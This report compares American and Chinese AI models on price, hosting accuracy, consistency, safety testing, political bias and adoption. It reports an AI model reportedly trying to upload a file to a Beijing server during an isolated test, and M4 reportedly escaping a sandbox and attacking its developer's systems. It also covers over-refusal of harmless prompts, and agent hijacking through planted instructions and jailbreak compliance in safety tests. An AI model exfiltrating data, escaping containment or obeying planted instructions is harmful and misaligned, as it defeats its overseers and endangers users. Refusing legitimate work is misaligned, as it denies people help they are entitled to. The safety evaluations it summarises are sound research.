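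GPT-6.1 Terra scored higher than all three Chinese models in the table and cost less, so none of them was the cheapest at its level. Among models scoring 36, Artificial Analysis (2026) named Meta's Muse Ember as the cheapest. If Chinese models still lead on price anywhere, it is most likely with low-cost models such as DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, but the evidence for them comes from earlier versions of the index.

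The American price advantage also depends heavily on OpenAI. Claude Opus 5.5 cost nearly twice as much per task as GLM-5.4 and almost six times as much as M4. A company that uses Claude could still save a lot by switching to a Chinese model, if the weaker model can do the work.

### Comparing cost at equal quality

A fair comparison starts with the quality the buyer needs. Each option is a model at one effort setting, with a score and a cost. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of options that no other option beats by scoring at least as high for less money, or higher for the same money. The best choice is the cheapest option on the frontier that meets the required score. For a buyer who needs a score of 47, GPT-6.1 Terra at $0.96 is a better choice than M4 at $1.74.

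Effort settings can change a model's cost tenfold, so they belong in the comparison. Artificial Analysis found in *How GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, Luna compare on intelligence vs cost* (2026) that for every setting of GPT-5.6 Terra, some setting of Sol or Luna was better value. Sol cost $0.18 per task at low effort, less than half of GLM-5.2's $0.44 at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol vs GLM-5.2*. But lower effort usually means a lower score, and some models are still poor value at low effort. Opus 5.5 at low effort, for example, cost about the same as GPT-6.1 Terra and scored 16 points lower.

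M4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro both score 47 on the index, but IT之家 reports that Kimi solves 68% of Terminal-Bench 4.1 tasks and M4 solves 56%. If their costs on that test matched their index averages, each solved task would cost about $5.40 with Kimi and $3.10 with M4. Kimi's higher success rate would narrow the price gap but not close it. A buyer with a different kind of work would need to measure both success rate and cost on a sample of that work.

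### What "cheaper" can mean

List prices show what customers will pay, but not what the provider spends. A low price may come from efficient hardware, a thin profit margin or a loss that the provider accepts to win customers. The reason matters because a subsidized price can rise once the provider stops covering the loss.

For open-weight models, the price also depends on the host. Seven providers offered GLM-5.4 on 3 December. One of them, PrimeIntellect, charged $0.10 per million tokens for cached input and slightly less than Z.ai for other tokens. With M4's token counts and 90% of the input cached, using PrimeIntellect would cost about 40% less than using Z.ai. GLM-5.4's cost of $5.08 therefore reflects Z.ai's prices as much as the model itself.

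Efficiency is hard to compare when models run on different hardware. According to Paul (2026), in *MiniMax unveils M4, claiming multimodal frontier-level AI built for constrained hardware*, MiniMax reports that M4 on Huawei's 950DT chip delivers three times the throughput of Kimi K3.1 on Nvidia's GB300 at 100 output tokens per second. The Huawei chip has half the memory and 13% of the computing power. One of MiniMax's techniques moves most of the model's stored working data from scarce high-speed memory to ordinary solid-state drives. But both the model and the chip differ, so the comparison can't show how much either contributed. Cost per task also depends on the cost of chips and electricity, which throughput doesn't measure.

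Anyone who downloads an open-weight model avoids token charges but has to pay for hardware, electricity and staff. These costs depend heavily on the model's size. M4 has 2.74 trillion parameters. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B has only 27 billion, yet Willison reports that it matched GPT-5.6 Luna on the August index.

The cost per task of self-hosting also depends on how busy the machines are. A hypothetical server that costs $20 an hour and can finish 100 tasks in that time costs $0.20 per task when fully busy, but $4 per task if the owner has only five tasks an hour.

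## Do test results carry over to real use?

Comparing hosts by price makes sense only if they all deliver the same model. They often don't, because a host may set the model up incorrectly or change how it runs to save money. Results in real use also depend on the harness, how consistently the model succeeds, what it refuses to do, and whether customers can access it.

### One model, many hosts

In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index of how accurately hosting companies run open-weight models. Artificial Analysis installs the official weights on its own servers, following the developer's instructions. It gives this reference copy and each host's service the same tests: 500 tool-use tasks, 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and 25 questions about long documents.

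The same model can score very differently depending on who hosts it. On the Humanity's Last Exam questions, the worst hosts of GLM-5.2 scored at most half as much as the reference copy. Some hosts of gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from OpenAI, scored 22% on tool use, while the reference copy scored 37%. But most hosts of DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the reference copy, and DeepSeek's own service did slightly better.

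In *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, Willison (2025) described similar differences a year earlier in an Artificial Analysis test of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, so the problem isn't specific to Chinese models. It affects more of the top Chinese models than top US models, though, because most of the Chinese ones are open-weight.

Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists several ways a host can lower a model's score. One is a tight output limit, which cuts the model off before it finishes reasoning. The lowest-scoring hosts of GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference copies.

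Compression, or *quantization*, stores each of the model's weights with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the host has to round the weights. The rounding slightly changes the model's choice of each token, and later tokens depend on earlier ones, so it tends to harm long answers more than short ones. But compression isn't always harmful. Even Artificial Analysis' reference copy of Kimi K3 stores part of the model in a 4-bit format.

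Faulty tool handling can do even more damage. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2 on vLLM, free software that many hosts use. On 4,000 requests, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls on Moonshot's official service but only 218 on vLLM. The software was leaving out the marker for the start of the model's reply, so the model often continued the user's text instead of replying. The software also inserted stray characters into some conversations and discarded usable tool calls because their labels had a slightly unusual format.

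After the developers fixed the formatting problems, the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000 without any change to the weights. Some of the remaining errors were calls to tools that weren't available in the conversation. Moonshot's own service blocks such calls, but vLLM didn't.

Moonshot AI began checking Kimi's hosts after users complained about the accuracy of Kimi K2's tool calls, according to its *K2 Vendor Verifier*. After K2 Thinking was released, users also reported odd benchmark scores. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of those scores to wrong settings for the randomness of the output. In November 2025, Moonshot sent 4,000 requests to each host. The table shows the share of tool calls with a valid format for two versions of Kimi K2.

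| Host | Kimi K2 0905 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.8% | 99.0% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 87% |
| Chutes | 97% | 83% |
| AtlasCloud | 72% | 96% |
| Together | 72% | 85% |

A host that runs one version of a model well may run another badly, so a company's general reputation is a poor guide. Valid formatting isn't enough to show that a host runs a model well either. All of Groq's tool calls for K2 0905 were valid, but Groq called tools on noticeably different requests than the official service did. Nebius called tools only about half as often as the official service.

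Moonshot judges these hosts against its own service, which competes with them, but Artificial Analysis has no such stake and found the same kind of problem.

Price is a poor guide to how service differs between hosts of the same model. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese open-weight models on a platform with 29 hosts in late 2025. Listed prices tended to stay close to the developer's own, while speed, maximum input length and error handling varied much more. The study comes from the company that runs the platform and doesn't test whether the answers were equally good.

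### Changing only the harness

Moonshot AI's results for Kimi K3 on DeepSWE, a coding test, show how easily a comparison of models can also reflect differences between their harnesses. Moonshot ran K3 in its own harness, Kimi Code, but took most of the rival models' scores from the test's official leaderboard. K3 scored 67.3 there with a different harness, mini-SWE-agent. That score is fairer to compare with the other models on the leaderboard, but a customer who plans to use Kimi Code may care more about Moonshot's own score.

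CAICT found a 14.5-point harness effect, nearly three times the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified. CAICT used different tasks, so its figure can't be used to adjust that gap, but it shows that a buyer could lose more by choosing the wrong harness than by choosing the lower-scoring model.

Memory management is one reason harnesses matter. Huxiu describes a user who tried to get a small Qwen model to repeat a task that Claude Opus had completed in Claude Code. When the model could keep only 32,000 tokens of history, the harness had to condense earlier work, and the model lost information, including which directory it was working in. With 128,000 tokens, it finished in one attempt. This is a single anecdote, but the user changed only that setting.

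Huxiu also cites a bug report in which the software reading Qwen3's tool calls shortened the number 50306 to 503. An agent could then look up order 503 instead of 50306 and act on it without any error message.

### Succeeding every time

Most benchmark scores measure how often a model succeeds on one run. A company that uses a model for the same job every day needs it to succeed every time. If each run has an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

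| Success rate on one run | Five in a row, if runs are independent | Five in a row, if the same tasks always succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% | 90% |
| 80% | 33% | 80% |

Suppose one model succeeds on 95% of runs and another on 90%. If runs are independent, the first will succeed on all five of five runs about 77% of the time and the second about 59%, so the lead grows from 5 points to 18. But if each model always solves the same tasks and always fails the others, the lead stays at 5 points. Two models with the same average score can therefore differ a lot in consistency.

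Real models fall between these extremes. GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success, it would have done so on only 1.6% of them.

*Arena首份智能体安全榜* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports a similar result for refusals from Arena's safety ranking of December 2026. Arena sent 735 dangerous requests to 15 open-weight models five times each. MiniMax's M3.1 Flash refused in 55.8% of runs. It refused all five times for 31.7% of the requests, compared with about 5% if the runs had been independent.

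Even the official Kimi service isn't very consistent. When Moonshot repeatedly sent the same requests to K2 Thinking on that service, the model's decisions about when to use a tool matched with an average F1 score of 76%. When one run used a tool, the next didn't about a quarter of the time. These results cover different tasks and models, so they can't show whether American or Chinese flagships are more consistent.

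Users who can check the results may benefit from a model's inconsistency, because they can run it several times and keep the best answer. In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran 21 American, Chinese and European models ten times each on 16 benchmarks. Choosing the best model for each question cut errors by 54% compared with the best single model. Choosing both the best model and the best of several runs cut them by 82%.

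Those figures assume a perfect checker that costs nothing. Most of the researchers work for Martian, a company that develops software for choosing between models. Choosing the best model helped much less on Terminal-Bench 2.0, cutting errors by only 14%. A cheap Chinese model makes extra attempts affordable. A programmer with good automatic tests can still get some of this benefit, but a customer-service agent can't try again after sending a wrong refund.

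### Evidence from companies and users

The most convincing field evidence would come from a company that randomly assigned tasks to an American or a Chinese model and had staff judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If the models' true success rates were 80% and 75%, the company would need about 1,100 tasks per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

None of the evidence here comes from such a trial. AA-Briefcase, the test of office projects, is closer to real work than most benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Kimi K3 at 1,543 on it in July, just behind Claude Fable 5 at 1,574. Under the usual Elo formula, evaluators would prefer Fable's work about 54% of the time. But K3 took nearly an hour per task on average, and someone waiting for the work would notice that more than the difference in rating.

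Li and colleagues' records of real requests measure use and speed rather than the quality of the models' work. In these records, customers often kept using old models after newer versions came out, perhaps because companies had already tested their software with the old model and didn't want to repeat the tests. A higher benchmark score might therefore take a long time to affect what companies use.

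Statements from companies that adopted Chinese models are weaker evidence. Gordon (2026) collects several in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*. Coinbase's chief executive said the company had halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Kimi and GLM. DoorDash's technology chief said giving "lower-level work" to Kimi had improved quality and reduced costs. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Kimi, and Airbnb has used Qwen for customer service.

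These are anecdotes. The companies may have changed other things at the same time, and a company whose switch failed is less likely to announce it. Coinbase's figure measures spending, not quality, and Composer 2's performance also depends on what Cursor added to Kimi.

Still, the statements show that some large American companies found Chinese models good enough for part of their work. DoorDash's use of Kimi for simpler tasks also fits CAISI's ability scale, on which two models that are far apart perform almost equally well when the tasks are easy enough.

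User reports are even weaker evidence, because users try different tasks on different equipment. In reports Huxiu gathered in June 2026, users mostly described Chinese models as strong on single questions and short coding tasks but less stable when editing many files or working for hours. One user thought a local Qwen model was about 95% as good as a Claude workflow, though it was wordier and needed clearer instructions about when to stop. Others said it was far behind Claude on complex tasks. Many of these users compared small models on home computers with American flagship models, so their complaints exaggerate the gap between the two countries' best models.

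### Hijacked agents and harmful requests

Attackers can plant instructions in emails or websites that an agent reads. In *agent hijacking*, the agent follows those instructions instead of the user's. In September 2025, CAISI reported that agents using R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model at the time, were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as agents using leading American models. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, said the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details in a simulation. The ratio alone doesn't show how common hijacking is, since it could mean 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%.

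CAISI also tested a common *jailbreak*, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safeguards. R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used it, compared with 8% for the American models.

These differences are too large to dismiss, but they come from tests of DeepSeek models that are now more than a year old. The Commerce Department, which oversees CAISI, also had a political interest in the result. Its secretary cited the evaluation as proof that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted".

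The choice of American models mattered too, because CAISI compared DeepSeek only with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Future of Life Institute (2025) collected scores for a wider group of models from HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark. The table shows each model's average over five tests and its score on one of them, HarmBench, which uses harmful requests. Higher scores mean safer responses.

| Model | Country | HELM Safety average | HarmBench |
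|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | US | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | US | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | US | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | US | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek R1 | China | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | US | 0.84 | 0.40 |

DeepSeek did slightly better than Grok 4, and the American models differed from each other more than DeepSeek differed from most of them. Comparing DeepSeek with Grok 4 would have given a very different impression from CAISI's comparison.

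Arena's December ranking is much more recent. Its requests came from real conversations and involved hacking, fraud and invasion of privacy. Each model worked in an environment without internet access, and another AI model judged whether it had helped. On average, the 15 models complied in about 15% of runs. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied in 8.4%, M3.1 Flash in 44.2%, and the American model Inkling 2 Small in 3.6%, the lowest rate.

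Two Chinese models differed far more from each other than Kimi did from the best American model tested. Arena hadn't yet tested closed models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, so the ranking can't show whether Kimi had caught up with them.

Models complied far more often when they started with a tool call than when they started with text (26.9% of runs versus 2.1%). In 29.5% of cases, a model refused after it had already taken an action. Deployers can reduce this risk by requiring approval before the agent uses its tools.

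Chinese developers also publish little about their own safety tests. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a Reuters report on a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The study found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021. Nine of those 31 models had results published by launch. The companies may have run other tests privately. The article gives no comparable figure for American developers, and because the Chinese figure covers all releases, it may not reflect practice for flagship models.

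### Refusing legitimate work

A model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a test made up only of harmful requests, so the index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) measures both how reliably models refuse harmful requests and whether they still answer harmless ones.

RefusalBench scores a model by subtracting its refusal rate on 235 harmless prompts from its refusal rate on 75 prompts it should refuse. A perfect model scores 1, and one that refuses both kinds equally often scores 0. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.01 because it refused almost nothing. One OpenAI model refused far more often but scored only 0.06, because it refused harmless prompts almost as often as dangerous ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B behaved like DeepSeek, so low refusal rates aren't limited to Chinese models.

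Refusals are a particular problem in security work because a company testing its own network may need the same attack code as a criminal, and a model usually can't verify who is asking. UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the American models with the outer safeguards off, so their scores may overstate what an ordinary customer can get.

Refusals can also interrupt general programming, as they did in Moonshot's SWE-Marathon tests, where Opus 4.8 had to stand in for Fable 5. But Moonshot competes with Anthropic, and one benchmark can't show how often refusals interrupt customers' work.

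### Political content

NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions. Kimi's answers matched about 26% of the party's talking points when CAISI asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic.

A company that uses Kimi only to write code may never notice the model's censorship in Chinese, but a Chinese-language news or education service probably would. CAISI changed its questions between the two evaluations, so the published scores can't be used to tell whether Kimi was better or worse than the DeepSeek models in the earlier report. In the December results, though, Kimi was about as censored in Chinese as DeepSeek R1-0528. Both evaluations cover 2025 models.

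*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested for a different kind of political bias by asking 12 American and 12 Chinese models to help people gain power or take it from others, and varying those people's nationalities. Models from both countries were more likely to help take power from the American side than from the Chinese side. The researchers had expected the bias to depend on the developer's country, but it didn't.

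Chinese models refused these requests somewhat more often, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.067). With only 12 models from each country, the test could easily have missed a real difference. PowerBench ran the models with reasoning switched off, so the results may not match ordinary use. Its results don't contradict CAISI's, because refusing to help is different from repeating false claims. They show that a developer's country isn't enough to predict every kind of political bias.

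### When Claude Fable 5 went offline

Customers who had just adopted Claude Fable 5 lost it within days. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and on 12 June the US government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using them. Chen (2026) reports in *Anthropic is complying with a government order* that the order applied inside and outside the United States, even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company took both models offline to comply, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).

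Officials had reportedly found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's newest AI models (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). Anthropic disputed the US government's reasoning and said it had received no specific details of the security concern (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Disables Top-Tier AI Models After US Order Limiting Foreign Access*, 2026).

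The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access began to return the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The interruption lasted about 19 days, or 5% of a year.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 a few days after the order and used the episode in its marketing to argue that no one should be able to withdraw frontier AI at any moment. Gordon reports that the company was also courting governments that wanted models they could run on their own hardware.

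The order covered only Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Anthropic's customers could still use Claude Opus 4.8 instead of switching to a Chinese model. Opus 4.8 scored 56 on the Intelligence Index that month, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 51 for GLM-5.2. For many customers, the interruption probably meant using a slightly weaker American model for a few weeks.

Chinese models have their own access risks. DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers in April, and by July the US Congress was investigating American companies' use of Chinese models. Airbnb responded that it used only a limited number, all open-source and hosted by approved American providers. A company that has downloaded a model's weights can keep running the model if the developer closes its service, but not legally if the company's own government bans it.

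## What do downloads, usage and derived models show?

By 2026, developers were downloading Chinese open-weight models more than American ones. Chinese models also handled most of the text on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use models from dozens of companies through one account. But American companies had far more app users, and closed models, which are mostly American, received most of the money spent on OpenRouter. These results can all be true because each measure counts something different.

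| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads | Requests for an open-weight model's files | Includes automated requests and leaves out closed models |
| Derived models | Published models that someone made by training or adapting another model | Counts a trivial change and a major improvement alike |
| Tokens on OpenRouter | Text that models read and write through the marketplace | Favors models that use many tokens and leaves out most of the market |
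| App users | People who use an app at least once in a week or month | Doesn't show which model answered or how much work it did |
| Company surveys | Companies that report using a model | Counts a brief trial and a company-wide system alike |
| Spending | Money that customers pay | Gives little weight to cheap models and none to free ones |

### Downloads and derived models

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) followed about 1,500 open language models from November 2023 to March 2026. They obtained past monthly download figures from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and began recording the site's download totals daily in July 2025. A download in their data is any request for a model's files, by a person or a program. They assigned each model to the country where its developer is headquartered.

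Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. The Chinese share of new derived models rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. The date of the crossover is less certain than the trend, because Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from the figures up to July 2025 but not from later ones. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* describes a separate study of Hugging Face data in which China also led, with 44% of downloads to 28% for the US.

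China's lead in downloads depends on one company, Alibaba. Its Qwen models had 942 million downloads, while all other Chinese models together had about 208 million, less than a third of the American total.

About three-quarters of the downloads were also of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far from the frontier. By May 2026 the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had 108 million downloads, while Moonshot's flagship Kimi K2.5 had 11.7 million. Small models are cheap to use in automated software tests, and a test that downloads one after every code change can add thousands of downloads, while a company that downloads Kimi once and serves it to a million customers adds only one.

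The totals also depend on who counts them. Hugging Face recorded about 2.05 billion Qwen downloads in 2026 up to mid-August, against 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). That is more than twice Lambert and Brand's Qwen total for the whole period to March, probably because use was growing and their list leaves out many models. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, but Alibaba told Fortune (2026) there were more than 300,000.

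Growth rates can mislead too. In September 2025, NIST reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, but judged that DeepSeek was behind American models in adoption.

### Can a small lead in quality produce a large lead in adoption?

Among open-weight models, China led in capability before it led in downloads. Its best open model passed the best American one on Arena in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, about seven months before China took the lead in downloads. Lambert and Brand found a similar change on Artificial Analysis' index. They also found that China's lead in capability was smaller than its lead in adoption. They suggest this is because people who use open models choose the best one by default, so a small advantage can attract most of the users.

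A model that beats its closest rival in only 56% of Arena votes would get all the downloads if every developer chose the top-ranked model.

Lambert and Brand don't test this explanation, and their data only partly support it. DeepSeek took the lead in capability with a very large model, but small Qwen models account for most of the lead in downloads. DeepSeek V3 is too large for people who need a model that runs on a laptop.

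The ranking of the two countries can also reverse among models of similar size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, six times as many as the next most downloaded model with 100 to 250 billion parameters.

Lambert and Brand's *Relative Adoption Metric* adjusts for differences in model size. It divides a model's downloads a given number of days after release by the tenth-highest count among leading models of similar size at the same age. Six months after its release, gpt-oss-120b scored 20. DeepSeek V3.2, which competes in the largest size class, stayed below 1. So an American model can be unusually popular for its size and age even when Chinese models lead in total downloads.

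### Tokens and money on OpenRouter

In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight Chinese models, from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*. Chinese models took the top five places again in the week of 5 to 11 October, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026). The October figures cover only OpenRouter, although the article describes them as worldwide use.

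Six of the nine most-used models on OpenRouter in the week ending 22 November were Chinese. They processed 111 trillion tokens, while the three American models processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. These nine models accounted for 62% of the platform's 210 trillion tokens. Chinese models would still have led that week if American models had processed all the rest, which would have brought the American total to 99 trillion. A year earlier, MiniMax M2 was the only Chinese model in the top nine.

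DeepSeek's two V4.1 Flash models processed about 80 trillion tokens. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of China's two highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index, processed about 4 trillion, according to *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026). Token volume is therefore a poor guide to which Chinese model is most capable.

American companies do much better when measured by spending than by tokens. In the week of 23 November, open-weight models handled 78% of tokens on OpenRouter, but closed models took nearly three-quarters of the spending, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). If both shares describe the same period, customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models. The split between open and closed models isn't exactly a national one, but Chinese developers accounted for at least 83% of open-weight tokens over the year, according to 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告*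 (2026).

Spending on software implementation, the platform's largest category of work, was less lopsided. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% and Kimi K3.1 Pro came second with 10.1% (陈, 2026, *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus*). Kimi's second place is much closer to its position in capability tests than its token ranking is.

Agents make token counts especially hard to interpret. They sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens in November but made only 21% of its requests, because they resend their earlier work at every step. The average agentic request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a human user. A model that takes twice as many steps to finish the same job will look more heavily used.

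### Who is missing from OpenRouter?

OpenRouter's figures leave out consumer apps, developers' own services, the large cloud platforms and models that companies run on their own machines. TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026), a podcast summary, gives a rough estimate that OpenRouter handled 1% to 2% of global token volume in February. The figures are also skewed toward developers who care about price, because OpenRouter makes it easy to compare prices and switch models, which is of little use to a customer such as a bank with a long contract for Claude.

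A second platform shows a similar shift toward open-weight models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that these models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026 on the AI Gateway of Vercel, a web-hosting company. Vercel's customers are also developers choosing among many models, so this is stronger evidence of a shift among such developers than across the whole market.

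American consumer apps have far more users than Chinese ones. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September. Alphabet said in October that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users (PPC Land, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says*, 2026). In China, ByteDance's Doubao had 155 million weekly users and DeepSeek had 81.6 million, according to figures Huxiu cited in June.

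These figures come from different months, and weekly users can't be compared directly with monthly ones, but the American apps clearly had a much wider reach. That reach isn't good evidence that their models are better. People may choose an app because it came with their phone, their friends use it or their government allows it.

Company surveys could help fill the gap between developers and consumers. *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) describes growing interest among large companies. A survey measuring that interest would need to ask which models a company uses, for what share of its work, and whether it uses them through a product, such as Cursor, that doesn't carry the name of the model's developer.

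### Can adoption reveal quality that tests miss?

Customers know things about their work that no benchmark covers. If a model scores well but keeps doing badly on real projects, customers will stop using it, and the drop in use could reveal the problem before a test does.

Changes in adoption in the weeks after launch may be the most useful sign, because the first downloads come partly from curiosity. On Lambert and Brand's adoption metric, Kimi K2.5 rose from 1.6 after a week to 9.6 after 90 days, while MiniMax M2.1 fell from 4.2 to 0.8. Developers may have found Kimi better than they expected and MiniMax worse. But hosting companies may also have added support for Kimi, or users may have switched to a newer MiniMax model.

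Price is the biggest obstacle to inferring quality from usage. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that low prices and open weights let Chinese models catch up in adoption while they were still behind in capability. Comparing Arena with OpenRouter supports this. American models led throughout 2026 on Arena, where voters don't see prices or model names when they choose, while Chinese models led in tokens on OpenRouter, where customers see both. The comparison is loose because the two sites have different users and tasks, but it suggests that people often use Chinese models because they are good enough for the price.

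Low prices can't be the whole explanation. Open models were already 10 to 100 times cheaper in 2025, yet their share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed at about 22% to 25% for most of that year, according to Tunguz (2025). OpenRouter attributes the later surge to open-weight models becoming good enough for agentic work, which is plausible and fits the improvement in their test scores. The growth of agents also made price more important, since a job that uses 24 times as many tokens multiplies any difference in price per token by 24.

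A researcher trying to infer quality from adoption would have to control for at least price, openness, access, law and trust. Trust can change even when capability doesn't. In October 2026, for example, the Canadian developer Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test (Stan, 2026, *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*). A company that believed the report might avoid Qwen however well it performed.

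None of the adoption figures above meets this standard. Lambert and Brand's metric adjusts only for size and age, and OpenRouter's rankings adjust for nothing. In a good experiment, researchers would give the same developers two unnamed models at the same price, running on the same company's servers. The developers could switch freely between them for several months, and the researchers would record which model they kept for each kind of work.

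### How use can improve models

A widely used model can get better because people adapt it, fix the software around it or pay for its developer's research. The evidence is strongest that wide use improves the service customers get, and much weaker that it makes the developer's next model more capable.

Better hosting software has the clearest effect. Fixes to vLLM, for example, made Kimi K2's tool calls far more reliable without changing its weights. Such fixes would probably have come later for a model with few users.

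Outside developers also build on each other's models. DeepSeek, for example, trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1, and the resulting model had 24.7 million downloads by May 2026. Independent developers, many of whom compress or adapt other people's models, accounted for 39% of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, up from 17% before 2022, according to Hugging Face (2026). This work can make a model cheaper to run or better at a particular job. It improves the original developer's next model only if that developer learns from it, and the data described here don't measure how often that happens.

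The value of user data is more speculative. Huxiu's June analysis argues that American companies stay ahead partly because their products give them records of real work to train on. That would be a serious disadvantage for developers of open-weight models, because they can't see what people do with copies on private servers. DeepSeek may learn less from a trillion tokens processed by other hosts than OpenAI learns from the same amount in its own products. But the analysis includes no experiment comparing models trained with and without such records.

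Chinese models can also create demand for Chinese chips. Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on them, and the model reached OpenRouter's top three within weeks of its release, according to Gul. Z.ai used chips from Huawei and other Chinese companies to run GLM-5. These examples show that Chinese hardware can support popular models, but not that the models' popularity improved the hardware, since American export controls gave developers a strong reason to use it anyway.

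Revenue can pay for researchers and computing power, but open-weight developers receive relatively little of it. DeepSeek's models handled 46% of open-weight tokens on OpenRouter and accounted for 31% of the spending on them. When another company hosts a model, that company collects the payment. Investors can make up the difference, and Nolan reported in August that DeepSeek was seeking $7.4 billion at a $74 billion valuation. Its popularity may have made raising money easier, though its research could also have attracted investors.

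### Chinese flagships that stay closed

Some Chinese developers have begun to keep their best models closed or delay publishing the weights. In early August, Alibaba said it would release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max the following week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). In November, it launched its next flagship, Qwen4-Max, without open weights.

MiniMax has restricted some of M4's abilities in the public version and plans to offer them only to a limited set of Chinese research institutions, as Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*. The company said M4 had been able to escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment) and attack MiniMax's own systems. DeepSeek has also announced stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models.

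Safety may not be a developer's only motive for keeping a model closed, because doing so also lets it keep the revenue and usage data that would otherwise go to other hosts.

If more companies do this, Hugging Face downloads will cover less of the Chinese frontier, and downloads could fall while use of Chinese models is still growing. Qwen4-Max offers a rough test of how much openness matters to customers. If they use it as much as they used Qwen3.8-Max, open weights were probably not the main attraction. But the new model is also more capable, by Alibaba's account, and costs 25% less per token than its predecessor at launch, so it could gain users even if many of them would have preferred open weights.
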